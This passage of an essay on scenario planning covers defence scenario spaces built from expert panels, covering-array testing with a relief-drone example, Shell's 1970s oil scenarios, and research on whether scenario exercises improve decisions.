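Between rounds, the analysts used thematic analysis to group the contributions by subject, remove duplicate arguments and make the wording consistent. For example, if one officer wrote "monsoon", another wrote "the wet" and a third wrote that trucks can't move in February, the analysts might merge all three into a theme called "season". Bowden and Williams (2013) report in *A Framework for Determining the Validation of Analytical Campaigns in Defence Experimentation* that the analysts' shares of this work overlapped, so that the grouping did not depend entirely on one person's reading.

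In the next round, the experts saw the themes and could challenge or change them. Removing duplicates also hid how many people supported each idea. Pincombe and colleagues wanted the experts to judge each idea on merit, without knowing the number or status of its supporters. The exercise had three rounds, and the median expert spent less than three hours on it in total.

The analysts arranged the results in a hierarchy, with strategic dimensions at the top, operational components below them and tactical elements at the bottom. In the fire-support example by Bowden and colleagues, physical environment is a dimension, and distance from the coast and sea state are its components. An element might be the height of the surf at one landing beach.

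The hierarchy connects strategic scenarios to tactical detail. Strategic scenarios are usually too vague for someone who has to decide how many landing craft to send, while a detailed tactical story can become inconsistent with the strategy it is supposed to serve. If both use the same hierarchy, an analyst can trace a tactical detail, such as the surf on the beach, up to a dimension in the strategic scenario and check that the two agree.

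### The six dimensions

The study produced six dimensions at the top level. The explanations after the colons are rough glosses:

- Own force capabilities: what the force can do and what equipment it has.
- Physical environment: terrain, climate, sea state and distance.
- Human terrain: the people who live where the force operates.
- Operational partnerships: the allies and agencies working alongside it.
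- Socio-political issues: the political and social pressures on the operation.
- Nature, diversity and intensity of threat: who opposes the force, in how many ways and how strongly.

Bowden and colleagues explain that a study generally focuses on one of these six dimensions, and the other five form the scenario space. If the Army is choosing between forces, it controls the "own force capabilities" dimension, so each option is a different value of that dimension. Including it in the scenario space as well would mean testing a force of tanks in a scenario where the force has no tanks. A government deciding which countries to form a coalition with would focus on operational partnerships and move own force capabilities into the scenario space.

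Such a study needs at most five dimensions. For a new fighter aircraft, Bowden and colleagues think the key dimensions are the physical environment and the threat. For most major systems, they add human terrain. Bowden and Williams recommend starting with every dimension and component and then removing the irrelevant ones. This is slower than starting with a blank page, but analysts can work through a list and give a reason for each removal instead of having to think of every relevant factor themselves.

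The dimensions are too broad to serve as measured axes. Nobody can rate one place's physical environment as 6 and another's as 9. To get measurable axes, analysts have to use the components of each dimension, which increases the number of axes. The fire-support example used five components from only three dimensions, and Bowden and colleagues say that a real assessment would have many more.

### Parameters and variables

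Once analysts have chosen the factors, Bowden and colleagues divide them into two classes. Parameters, such as the type of environment or mission, have values with no natural order. Variables, such as sea state, enemy numbers or convoy speed, have values that an analyst can order. The variables become the axes of a chart, such as threat against sea state, and the analyst draws separate charts for different parameter values. Putting jungle, desert and city along an axis would wrongly suggest that desert is halfway between the other two.

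The distinction also affects how many tests an analyst needs. If a drone flies safely in wind of 5 and 10 metres per second, it will very probably fly safely at 7. But safe landings in a field and on a flat roof are little evidence that it can land safely in a forest clearing. An analyst can therefore test a variable at a few values and estimate the results in between, but has to test each value of a parameter that matters.

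Bowden and colleagues describe variables as factors for which we can objectively determine whether one value is "better" than another. This requires more than values that can be put in order. Temperatures can be ordered, but the common drone works from 0 to 40 °C, so neither the lowest nor the highest temperature is best. An analyst who assumes that performance always gets worse in one direction will miss a failure at the other end.

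Some of their examples are also hard to classify. They list the type of airframe as a variable, although airframes have no obvious order. They treat support from the local government as a parameter but resistance from the local population as a variable, though an analyst could score both from low to high. A factor's class seems to depend partly on how the analyst measures it, so it's worth looking for a measurable quantity behind a list of types. For example, visibility in metres and the share of the ground that a truck can cross might replace "jungle" and "desert".

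### Setting the levels

A variable such as wind speed has infinitely many values, so analysts usually pick a few levels. A poor choice can hide a critical uncertainty. For example, the common drone tolerates wind up to 10 metres per second and the weather-resistant one up to 14. If the agency tests them at 0, 8 and 16, both pass at 0 and 8 and fail at 16, so wind seems to make no difference to the choice. If the middle level is 12 instead of 8, only the weather-resistant drone passes at that level.

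Good levels therefore fall on either side of the points where options might fail. Analysts can often estimate these points from manufacturers' limits. Levels can also mark points where the requirement changes. *Scenario Selection Method for System Scenario Analysis* (Ferris, Barker and Adcock, 2016) gives the example of a vessel that has to operate fully in moderate seas, may need protective measures in rougher seas and only has to survive in the roughest. Planners who demanded full performance in all seas would rule out cheaper designs that meet these requirements.

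### Points, regions and very large sets

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Five dimensions at three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and ten give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If one combination takes a day of wargaming, the first set takes about a working year and the second takes 243 working years. A computer model that needs one second per combination could run the second set in about 16 hours. But splitting each of five dimensions into four components gives 20 axes and about 3.5 billion combinations, which would take the same model 110 years.

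Analysts can sample this space using points or regions. A point has one exact value for each factor, such as a temperature of 3 °C and a headwind of 9 metres per second. Computer models need these exact values, and another team can use them to repeat a test. A region covers a range of values, such as "cold and windy". Regions suit group discussions, where officers can consider cold and windy weather without assuming an exact temperature. However, if an option succeeds in one part of a region and fails in another, the analyst has to divide the region.

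The number of scenarios varies widely. Bowden and colleagues cite work that used one extremely complex scenario, a small and diverse set, or millions run by computer. Many planners keep only the two highest-ranked factors and cross them to make four scenarios. This method is easy to explain but leaves every other factor out of the structure.

The work with one complex scenario seems to be an earlier project by Pincombe and Adrian Pincombe, which *Scenario Planning Methodology for Future Conflict* (Dowse, 2021) describes in more detail. Planners first develop a core strategy, then alter scenarios until the strategy fails. This should find weaknesses faster than working through a grid, because the planners look where failure is likely. The method is less suitable for comparing options. Each faces different tests, so one may look weaker only because its testers had better ideas.

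Analysts can also skip scenarios and ask how far along each dimension an option keeps working. Bowden and colleagues use this idea to define the feasible scenario space, the part of the space where an option succeeds at acceptable risk.

Ferris and colleagues reduce the work by breaking missions into actions. Delivering vaccines and collecting blood samples are different drone missions, but both include taking off, cruising and landing, so an engineer can study a landing in heavy rain once and use the result for both. The method also includes listing the transitions between actions, such as loading and unloading, because accidents happen during them and people tend to forget them when describing missions. Ferris and colleagues had not yet worked through an example, so it isn't clear how much effort the method saves. It could also miss problems that build up over a whole mission, such as a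 battery that drains a little with each action.

### Leaving out combinations

Some combinations of factor levels can't occur, so a drone test, for example, doesn't need to cover snow at 30 °C. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* presents a systematic way to remove them. Assessors judge how consistent each pair of levels is, and an algorithm keeps the combinations whose pairs are most consistent. It then finds the smallest set of these that includes every level of every factor at least once.

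For preparatory work, this kind of filter can remove too much. A poor militia with precise long-range weapons might once have seemed inconsistent, but cheap drones have made it ordinary. If analysts keep only the combinations that seem most plausible, they end up making the forecast they were trying to avoid. It is safer to remove only impossible combinations, even if some of the rest seem odd.

Including every level once is also weak coverage. With five three-level factors, it takes only three scenarios, one with every factor low, one with every factor in the middle and one with every factor high. Those scenarios contain only 30 of the 90 possible pairs of levels. For instance, none combines a low temperature with a heavy load.

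### Covering every pair with eleven tests

Software testers have the same difficulty with programs that have many settings, and they often solve it with a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength. An array of strength 2 covers every pair of values for any two factors.

Any two three-level factors have nine pairs of values, so covering every pair takes at least nine tests. Eleven tests are enough for five such factors. The table applies an eleven-test array to the drone with 50 km of range. Cold, headwind and load each reduce its range by 4 km at moderate levels and 8 km at severe levels. Rain and the landing site do not affect its range.

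| Test | Temperature | Headwind | Load | Rain | Landing site | Range (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mild | calm | light | dry | field | 50 |
| 2 | mild | moderate | medium | downpour | roof | 42 |
| 3 | cool | calm | medium | drizzle | clearing | 42 |
| 4 | cold | moderate | light | drizzle | roof | 38 |
| 5 | cool | strong | medium | dry | roof | 34 |
| 6 | cool | moderate | heavy | drizzle | field | 34 |
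| 7 | mild | strong | heavy | drizzle | clearing | 34 |
| 8 | cold | calm | heavy | downpour | roof | 34 |
| 9 | cool | strong | light | downpour | clearing | 38 |
| 10 | cold | moderate | heavy | dry | clearing | 30 |
| 11 | cold | strong | medium | downpour | field | 30 |

The agency's eleven tests include all nine pairs of values for any two of the five factors, and they replace the 243 tests needed to cover every combination. The drone has enough range for the 28 km route in all eleven. But no test combines cold weather, a strong headwind and a heavy load, which together reduce the drone's range to 26 km, so passing every test doesn't show that the drone can be trusted on the route.

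This is a general limit of pairwise testing. Any three of the factors have 27 combinations of values, and eleven tests can cover at most eleven. According to *Overview of Covering Arrays*, in the manual for the statistics program JMP, an array of strength t can detect failures that involve up to t factors. To be sure of catching the drone's failure, the agency would need an array of strength 3, which takes at least 27 tests here.

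Covering arrays save more tests as the number of factors grows. For ten two-level factors, which have 1,024 combinations, the mathematician Colbourn gives an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three factors. However, finding the smallest array is difficult. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) notes that the best known arrays come from many different constructions and algorithms.

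Whether arrays of low strength are enough depends on how many factors a failure usually involves. The US standards agency NIST reports that for most software packages, strength 6 or less is enough to find all errors. The same number may not hold for wars or disasters. Historians may dispute the causes of a lost campaign for decades because they can't rerun it thousands of times, as a programmer can rerun a program to find out which settings cause a crash.

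### How much a few scenarios can prove

Force planners have a particular reason to worry about small samples of scenarios, because threats can change within months but replacing ships and aircraft takes decades. Planners usually write a limited set of scenarios, find a force that copes with them and assume that the set represents all possible futures. This leaves open how likely a force chosen for a few short scenarios, or vignettes, is to work in all the others.

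The calculation is simple if someone draws the scenarios at random from the whole space. Suppose an option fails in a fraction f of the space. The chance that it passes n random tests is

(1 − f)ⁿ

An option that fails in 45% of the space still has a 5% chance of passing five tests. Five passes are therefore weak evidence that an option works nearly everywhere. The planners would need 299 tests to reduce the chance that an option passes them all to 5% if it fails in only 1% of the space.

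The calculation applies only if planners choose scenarios at random, which they rarely do. Five passes mean even less if planners pick situations they already know how to handle, and more, though it's hard to say how much, if they look for situations in which the option might fail. The share of combinations in which an option fails also isn't the probability that it will fail, because an enemy may choose one of those combinations even if they make up only 1% of the space.

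Sometimes a few tests can stand for the rest. If more severe conditions always make performance worse, one test at the most severe combination is enough. The drone's range behaves this way, so one test in cold weather, with a strong headwind and a heavy load, would have exposed the failure that eleven carefully arranged tests missed. Under the weaker assumption that any point between two successes is also a success, an option that passes at all 2⁵ = 32 corners of a five-variable space must succeed everywhere inside it. Neither shortcut works across the values of a parameter, because there are no intermediate values between, for example, a roof and a forest clearing.

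Ferris and colleagues doubt that analysts can rely on a single worst case, because the conditions lie in different dimensions and can interact in complicated ways. For example, cold reduces the energy a drone can draw from its battery, while hot air is thinner and gives its rotors less lift. Either could ground the drone first, depending on the load and the length of the route.

Real studies often cover very little of the scenario space. Bowden and Williams describe a year-long Australian study in 2003 that compared ten combinations of mortars and artillery. The team used several methods, including wargames and simulation, but tested the options with only one brigade plan and one set of terrain, across four very different fire missions. The results changed several projects in the country's defence plan. In a second study, the team wargamed a concept in three types of terrain but, for lack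 of resources, used only the most dangerous type in the later stages. Bowden and Williams acknowledge the narrow range of environments as a weakness of both studies.

### Weaknesses of asking experts

All these calculations start from a list of factors that people supply. Adding people helps if they think of factors independently. If each expert has a 5% chance of naming a factor, the chance that all 69 miss it is 0.95⁶⁹, or about 3%. But if the factor lies outside the group's experience, each expert's chance of naming it may be close to zero, and asking another hundred officers with the same training will hardly improve the group's chance of finding it.

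Pincombe acknowledges that his method relies on past experience, so it finds factors that have been critical before. He compares it with regression, or fitting a line to data, which is reliable inside the range of the data and doubtful outside it. Officers who all served in the same two wars are likely to agree with one another, and their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation. If no expert names a factor, it will not appear in the scenario space, however many combinations the analysts test. Tagarev and Ivanova (2023) see a similar problem in defence planning generally, where planners commonly design scenarios around one vision of the future world, and this makes deeper changes hard to represent.

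Pincombe and colleagues try to reach saturation of ideas from every relevant group of experts. In this kind of research, saturation usually means that further answers add nothing new. It is a sensible point to stop asking one group, but it doesn't show what another group would have said.

The choice of panel is therefore one of the most important decisions in the exercise. *Improving the practical application of the Delphi method in group-based judgment* (Belton, MacDonald and colleagues, 2019) includes it in the first of its six steps. Bowden and colleagues want a representative sample of experts who have learned to judge this kind of problem and are motivated to contribute. As a humorous example of a panel without such expertise, Pincombe polled some eight-year-old boys about future land warfare, and they predicted very large nuclear-powered tanks with rotating flails.

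Dowse raises a more serious objection to the Army panel. Its members knew land warfare, so he questions whether their six dimensions suit a conflict in which cyberattacks and manipulated information could be decisive. Dowse spent 37 years in the Air Force, where his last posts included work on the defence department's communications and information technology, so it isn't surprising that he noticed this gap. His objection is a small example of how different experts produce different lists.

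The gap may be narrower than he suggests, because a cyberattack fits under "nature, diversity and intensity of threat". But that heading covers almost anything an enemy does, so it is too broad to prompt anybody to test for a cyberattack. If no component beneath it concerns computer networks, analysts who work from the list will probably never run a test with the networks switched off.

Dowse warns that outsiders may not know enough about what military forces can do, while insiders may reinforce the way the organisation already works. He suggests a balance of both. Pincombe and colleagues recognised that their panel fitted one purpose and, according to Dowse, said that scenarios for the joint force would need a similar exercise with appropriate participants.

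Merging answers also risks erasing minority views, though it can help them too, since one person's idea appears beside the popular ones without a count of supporters. Suppose forty officers say that rain makes roads impassable, and one engineer says that roads wash out because nobody clears the drains beneath them. An analyst could easily put all 41 answers under "weather" and lose the engineer's point about maintenance, which would suggest different scenarios, including one in which a road fails in ordinary rain.

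The engineer could object in the next round if he recognises his idea under its new name and has time to argue for it. A second analyst might also notice the difference. Both safeguards work better if the analysts keep the original answers attached to each theme, so that anyone who reads the "weather" theme can still find the answer about blocked drains.

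## Scenarios written as causal stories, and whether they improve decisions

The standard way to write scenarios uses far fewer factors than a covering array. Planners pick the two uncertainties that seem to matter most, combine two possible outcomes of each to get four futures, and write a story about how each future could come about. Practitioners call this method intuitive logics. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Herman Kahn, a physicist known for his work on nuclear strategy, and Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Shell.

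### The intuitive logics method

Suppose the relief agency is deciding whether to buy twenty drones and employ its own pilots for the next ten years. A team using intuitive logics would go through five steps:

1. **List the driving forces.** The team writes down whatever could shape those ten years from outside, such as airspace rules, donors' budgets, customs delays, battery prices and the frequency of floods.
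2. **Rank them by impact and uncertainty.** A force that scores high on both goes to the top. Here the top two are airspace rules and donors' budgets.
3. **Cross the top two.** Each force gets two contrasting values, which makes four cells.
4. **Write a causal story for each cell.** The story explains how the world gets there from the present.
5. **Test the strategy.** The team asks how the plan would do in each story and what would improve it.

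The result might look like this:

| | Donors raise budgets | Donors cut budgets |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments allow long flights** | The fleet flies all season | The agency can't pay its pilots |
| **Governments ban long flights** | The fleet stays in a warehouse | The agency sells the fleet at a loss |

The story for the top right cell could begin with a cyclone that cuts off a coastal district. Helicopters can't get through, and public anger pushes the government into allowing long drone flights. Delivery companies then move in and prices fall, so donors conclude that the agency no longer needs its own fleet. The story gives a reason permissive rules and small budgets might occur together, which the bare cell does not. It also suggests a different plan, in which the agency buys flights from the delivery companies.

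### What is lost when many dimensions become two

If the team listed ten forces with two values each, there would be 1,024 combinations. Each of the matrix's four cells would contain 256 of them, but the story in that cell would describe only one, so the team would test its plan against only four combinations.

The other eight forces can still appear in the stories, but the writers choose their values to suit the plot. A government that is relaxed about airspace will probably seem relaxed about imports too, so both stories with permissive rules may have fast customs. Nobody then tests the plan against permissive rules and batteries stuck at the port. This combination is quite realistic, since the medical programme in Manipur and Nagaland was flying drones while it struggled to import components under licence.

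Four scenarios can cover every pair of values for at most three two-level factors, while six can do so for ten. But an algorithm would have to choose the combinations, and writing a believable story for each may be difficult.

Silberzahn makes a related criticism in *The Limitations of Scenarios in an Uncertain World*. Scenarios usually rest on a few variables because more would be unmanageable. He also points out that plausibility is a value judgement. In his example, colleagues would have laughed at an official who advised the German government in spring 2016 to prepare for Brexit. Requiring a story may make this worse, since planners are likely to drop a condition if they can't explain how it would arise.

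In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), Wack describes a disappointing early experiment with a scenario matrix at Shell's French company around 1970. The planners combined two uncertainties, the availability of natural gas and the future of France's restrictive oil regime, into four scenarios. Writing all four in the detail of a normal company plan would have almost quadrupled the work, and the strategies they suggested were obvious and conflicted with one another. Wack concluded that combining obvious uncertainties did little to help anyone decide.

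### What Shell's scenarios said

In 1971, Shell's planning system relied on forecasts that looked six years ahead. Separate longer-term studies had suggested that oil would change from a buyers' market to a sellers' market, so the company began experimenting with scenarios that year.

The planners wrote four scenarios. The first continued existing trends, the second tripled the tax that oil-producing governments took, the third halved economic growth, and the fourth shifted demand towards coal and nuclear power. Wack thought this a respectable set, but top managers could do nothing with it. They were used to uncertainty and had often decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, but for those decisions they had geological theory and comparisons with similar sites. They had nothing like that for judging the four scenarios.

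The planners then looked for what Wack calls predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and the cities downstream a few days later.

For oil, this meant studying each producing country's interests. Iran could spend more money, but its reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would want higher prices instead of higher production. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves, but it couldn't usefully spend the income from the 20 million barrels a day that oil companies wanted it to produce by 1985. According to Wack, no producer had both ample reserves and ample ability to spend the revenue. Meanwhile, oil imports by the United States, Europe and Japan were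 about to grow faster than ever.

In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios to top management. In the A family, an interruption in oil supply came in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The family's three versions differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the problem.

The B family described ways the interruption might not happen, largely to show managers how unlikely those ways were. One version needed about ten years of low economic growth. Another needed three "miracles": huge discoveries, producers willing to deplete their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If the provinces were independent, the chance that a given three would all succeed was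 0.3³, or 2.7%. In the last version, the world muddled through. Wack says the planners could not justify it rationally but included it because the worst does not always happen.

By 1973 Shell's planners regarded a supply squeeze as certain, with only its timing, its size and people's reactions unknown. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios that delayed it by five and fifteen years, roughly the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off. They used these to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a squeeze that didn't come. Three other simulations placed the oil shock before, during and after an economic downturn.

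In October 1973, war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil soon quadrupled. Pincombe's claim that Shell had prepared for a squeeze without predicting the embargo fits this account, but Shell did predict the squeeze. Wack writes of the coming disruption that "we knew it would happen", although Wilkinson and Kupers, in Harvard Business Review (2013), say that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. The phantom scenarios and the simulations were the preparatory part of the work, because they tested Shell's plans against times and conditions that the planners had no particular reason to expect.

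### How far Shell's results can be credited to scenarios

Shell's scenarios were less accurate about oil prices than their reputation suggests. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, gives the figures in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). A Shell paper from January 1971 included no prices above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later, the highest price in Shell's scenario book was $6.15, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson had privately guessed $10 to $12, and he says prices rose about as he expected.

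Shell's most extreme scenario therefore reached only about half to 60% of that price. The planners had identified price as critical and correctly expected it to rise, but their range stopped far too low. A refinery that was just profitable at $6.15 would have passed the test in every scenario and could still have lost money a year later.

Many managers also did little with the scenarios. Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them in the months after the 1972 presentations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* says the company ignored its first scenarios because a small group of central planners wrote them without involving enough senior leaders. Wack says the 1973 set worked better because it addressed managers' main concerns, although he acknowledges that the events of that October convinced anyone who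 still had doubts.

Shell (2013) claims that the 1973 scenarios brought gains of billions of dollars, because the company sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. How much of this came from the scenarios depends on what Shell would have done without them. Once prices had quadrupled, any oil company could see that demand might grow more slowly. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) notes that other oil companies also warned governments of shortages.

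An assessment that credits the scenarios for the refineries should also assign them some blame for Shell's losses on a nuclear reactor. One of the 1971 scenarios envisaged much more nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Jimmy Davidson, who headed Shell's planning group, recalled that the scenario work led directly to the company's investments in coal and nuclear power. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back the stake in 1981.

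Historians disagree about how much Wack's scenarios influenced Shell. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the method from American planning for nuclear war to its use in corporations. According to Turnbull, Fosbrook doubts that Wack's scenarios changed Shell's operations and sees the method more as a product of business schools. Turnbull welcomes this scepticism but says Wack's papers show that his work did influence the company.

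Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, argues that Wack's 1985 articles started a good deal of mythmaking, and that Shell also used scenarios to influence governments and the public. Turnbull describes one such effort in Britain, where Shell promoted energy saving partly to discourage nationalisation. Shell's case is therefore harder to judge, because a scenario written to persuade a government may exaggerate a danger that one written as a neutral test would not.

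Shell's experience is decent evidence that studying causes can reveal a problem that extrapolation misses, but poor evidence that writing scenarios makes companies richer.

### How causal stories can mislead

Derbyshire and Wright (2014), in *Preparing for the future*, argue that intuitive logics is limited as a way to prepare because it emphasises how one event causes the next. They say this emphasis gives, for example, a misleading impression of how useful "weak signals" and "early warnings" are.

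A story in which a cyclone makes a dam overflow and flood a valley may lead the agency to watch for cyclones. But the valley could also flood because a landslide blocks the river or an operator opens the wrong gate. If cyclones cause 40% of the floods, even a perfect cyclone warning system misses the other 60%. If the agency keeps its drones in another province until the alarm sounds, it may be worse off than with no warning system at all.

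Warnings can also be wrong too often to act on. Suppose a political crisis closes the border in 5% of years, and angry speeches precede 80% of these crises but also occur in 20% of ordinary years. The chance of a crisis after angry speeches is

0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 17%

About five times in six, the agency would move its stocks and no crisis would follow. Whenever one did, the speeches would look like an obvious warning in hindsight.

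Shell's A family illustrates the objection. Its story tied the interruption to the renegotiation of 1975, but it came two years early, after a war. A manager who had accepted the analysis and planned to be ready by 1975 would have been too late.

Some early warnings work. Rain on the upper Ganges is a good warning for places downstream because the water can only flow that way and people have seen it do so many times. MIT Sloan Management Review describes another system that worked, at the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces. Every quarter, 15 experts assessed about 100 signals and chose 20 to 30 to debate. The system picked up a slowdown in the commercial use of radio tags, and the agency adjusted its logistics strategy sooner as a result. We can't tell from one success how many important changes the experts missed, or how many of the other signals turned out not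 to matter.

### Leaving causes out

Derbyshire and Wright propose a step-by-step method that omits causation. They attribute uncertainty to indeterminism, meaning that the past does not fully determine what happens next. If they are right, a story may have no complete chain of causes to describe. They call their method "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's word for things that gain from disorder, and offer it as either a replacement for scenario planning or a complement to it.

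Planners can leave out causes and start from a condition that would hurt them. For the relief agency, that might be ten days without electricity at the depot. A storm, a strike, an unpaid bill or a cyberattack could each produce it, and a generator would help in every case, so the agency doesn't have to guess which will happen or even think of them all. Someone who believes that every event has a cause can plan this way too, because planners can't use causes they don't know about.

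The same reasoning explains why Pincombe cites Derbyshire and Wright. A point in a scenario space, such as 3 °C with a headwind of 9 metres per second, doesn't include a causal history, so an analyst can test a drone under those conditions without explaining what caused them.

Causation still matters in the test, because the agency has to know that cold weakens a battery and a headwind drains it faster. But the analyst does not explain how these conditions arise.

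That explanation is sometimes useful. If the power failed because of an unpaid bill, paying on time is much cheaper than buying a generator. If it failed because the depot is under two metres of water, a generator will probably be under water too. One cause can produce several conditions, so planners who consider only a power cut may miss the flood that comes with it. Causal analysis also helped Shell's planners judge which futures to take seriously. They could have identified a fourfold price rise as a danger with a purely non-causal approach, but managers wouldn't have learned from it why the three miracles were so improbable.

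### Adding other kinds of cause

In *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis* (2016), Derbyshire and Wright keep causal stories but argue that in practice the method concentrates too much on what Aristotle called efficient causes, the events or actions that bring something about. They add his three other kinds of cause.

A flood at the agency's depot can illustrate all four causes. The efficient cause is the storm. The material cause is what things are made of, such as the earth in an embankment that softens when wet. The formal cause is how things are arranged, such as the depot being at the lowest point of the valley. The final cause is a purpose, such as saving a city when engineers release water towards the depot. A team that asked only what might trigger a flood would probably talk about storms. Asking about the other causes could lead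 it to consider the embankment, the site and the engineers' priorities, which it can examine without predicting a particular storm.

This reduces but does not remove the risk that planners will watch only one trigger. Even with four headings, people can only list causes they can think of. Longer lists of causes are also harder to fit into four stories.

Another proposed improvement is to test the scenario writers' intuitions. In an article described by Chermack and colleagues, Sadler-Smith and Metz recommend testing two kinds. Expert intuition comes from repeated experience of similar situations and can reinforce business as usual. A "holistic hunch" combines scattered signals into a new idea, but people may misapply it or dismiss it. Testing both is sensible, although a hunch about the distant future is hard to test for the same reasons a forecast is.

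### Stories and probabilities

A vivid story can also make an event seem more likely. In his work on expert political judgement, Tetlock found that scenario exercises can inflate people's probability estimates. This can happen when people judge several stories separately and find each convincing. An agency's staff might say there is a 20% chance that the main road will close next season. After reading stories about closures caused by a flood, a landslide and a strike, they might give these chances of 12%, 9% and 8%. If no two could happen together, the total would be 29%, even though the staff had learned nothing new about the road.

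The usual defence of preparatory scenarios is that they carry no probabilities. Shell's planners avoided assigning probabilities to their scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s because doing so assumes a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which a handful of stories about a distant future is not. Dividing 100% among four stories makes no sense if most of what could happen is in none of them.

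This defence holds better for the method than for the people who use it. A manager who reads a gripping account of a landslide may spend more on landslides whether or not the account gives a probability. Even Wack called the A family of scenarios the most likely outcome. Plain test points may have an advantage here because a row in a table is less gripping than a story, but that is a guess about psychology that needs testing.

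### Experiments on decision-makers

Scenario planning is popular but has had few tests. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science as illustrated*, cites a count of 23 distinct approaches to creating scenarios and says researchers have tested few of them for effectiveness.

When people estimate ranges for uncertain quantities, they usually make them too narrow, so the true value falls outside them more often than they expect. Paul Schoemaker, a leading advocate of scenario planning, found in experiments that working through scenarios could widen these ranges. This helps people who are overconfident, but a range can be almost certain to contain the true value and still be too wide to be useful, such as a forecast that next year's oil price will be between $1 and $1,000.

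Meissner and Wulf found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a drone that completes eight deliveries in ten sounds better than one that fails two in ten. It is an improvement when decisions depend less on wording, but people can still consistently choose the wrong option.

Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts on real investment questions. In one case, described in MIT Sloan Management Review, senior transport specialists strongly favoured building large infrastructure projects immediately. After considering four long-term scenarios for freight, they moved towards more flexible approaches, such as funding particular regions and building some large projects in stages.

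This is closer to a real decision than a laboratory task is, and the recommendation changed in the direction that advocates of scenarios would hope for. But the new recommendation was not necessarily better. Staging a project costs more if demand grows steadily and the whole project turns out to be needed. The experts may also have guessed the purpose of the exercise, because showing someone four very different futures is a fairly strong hint that flexibility would be a good answer.

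In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) studied scenarios derived from computer simulations rather than written as stories. In this approach, called scenario discovery, analysts run a model many times and use statistical algorithms to find the sets of conditions in which a policy fails to meet its goals. Each set becomes a scenario.

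The two experiments concerned how to describe these sets. The drone with a range of 50 km fails on a 28 km route whenever cold, headwind and load together reduce its range by more than 22 km. Separate limits on the three factors would either include some safe flights or leave out some failures. A single limit on a new variable, the total range lost, describes the failures exactly. Combining variables in this way amounts to rotating the axes of the scenario space.

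Users preferred the simpler, more accurate descriptions that rotation made possible, but mainly when the combined factors were similar in kind. For example, three drains on the same battery are easy to add up, but few people would know what a weighted sum of headwind and customs delay meant, even though it might fit the data equally well.

Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts, who found scenarios from qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. The experts thought computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options. An agency could therefore use stories to start a discussion and a model to choose which drone to buy. But the study measured what people preferred and found useful, which may not be what improves their decisions.

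### Whether the method is a placebo

The management theorist Russell Ackoff compared most corporate planning to a rain dance at the end of the dry season, after which the dancers take credit for the rain. Maltby and Conway, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, quote him in *Complex thinking and reasoning* (2018) and ask whether foresight methods are mostly a placebo.

Maltby and Conway suspect that the benefits of scenarios may come from bringing a diverse group together, giving it time and getting it to look at a problem differently. As a parallel, they cite a review of decision aids for doctors. The review found that doctors' own judgement was assessed in only 15 of 131 cases, and that the aid outperformed that judgement in only 2 of 21 comparisons. Maltby and Conway do not test their suspicion about scenarios, and evidence about medicine can't settle it.

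An experiment could show whether any benefit of scenario planning comes from the scenarios or from the discussion around them. Researchers could give some teams a full scenario exercise and other, equally varied teams the same number of hours of ordinary structured discussion. If both groups improved equally, the discussion would explain the improvement, and organisations could skip the scenario matrix. A study that compares scenario planning with doing nothing can't separate the two explanations.

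The researchers would also need a measure of success beyond the participants' satisfaction. For preparatory scenarios, each team could choose an option, and the researchers could then test it against conditions that no team had seen. A team would score higher for finding a sturdier option, but not for merely becoming more confident.

### What organisations do with their scenarios

The most recent research is mainly about how scenarios are used. Chermack and five colleagues introduce a 2026 special issue of *California Management Review* with four articles: a study of company reports, a case study, an article on intuition and a framework for valuing investments. None is an experiment. All six work on scenario planning and clearly favour it, but two of the articles they describe contain findings that are awkward for that view.

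Wade and colleagues examined public reports from 24 large Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change. Many treated climate scenarios as a "box-ticking" exercise. Most said little about how they built the scenarios or how the results informed strategy, and only some showed concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management. Companies may do more internally than they publish, but requiring scenarios evidently does not ensure that companies use them to choose between options.

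Around 2011, a chemical company that MIT Sloan Management Review calls Alchemy tested its supply-chain strategy for the Asia-Pacific region against four scenarios and gave priority to initiatives that could succeed in several. By mid-2014, initiatives that worked in most scenarios had advanced smoothly, while the company was suspending those that suited only one. The scenarios seem to have affected what the company did. But the favored initiatives could have advanced because the company gave them priority, so their progress is not independent evidence that they were the right ones.

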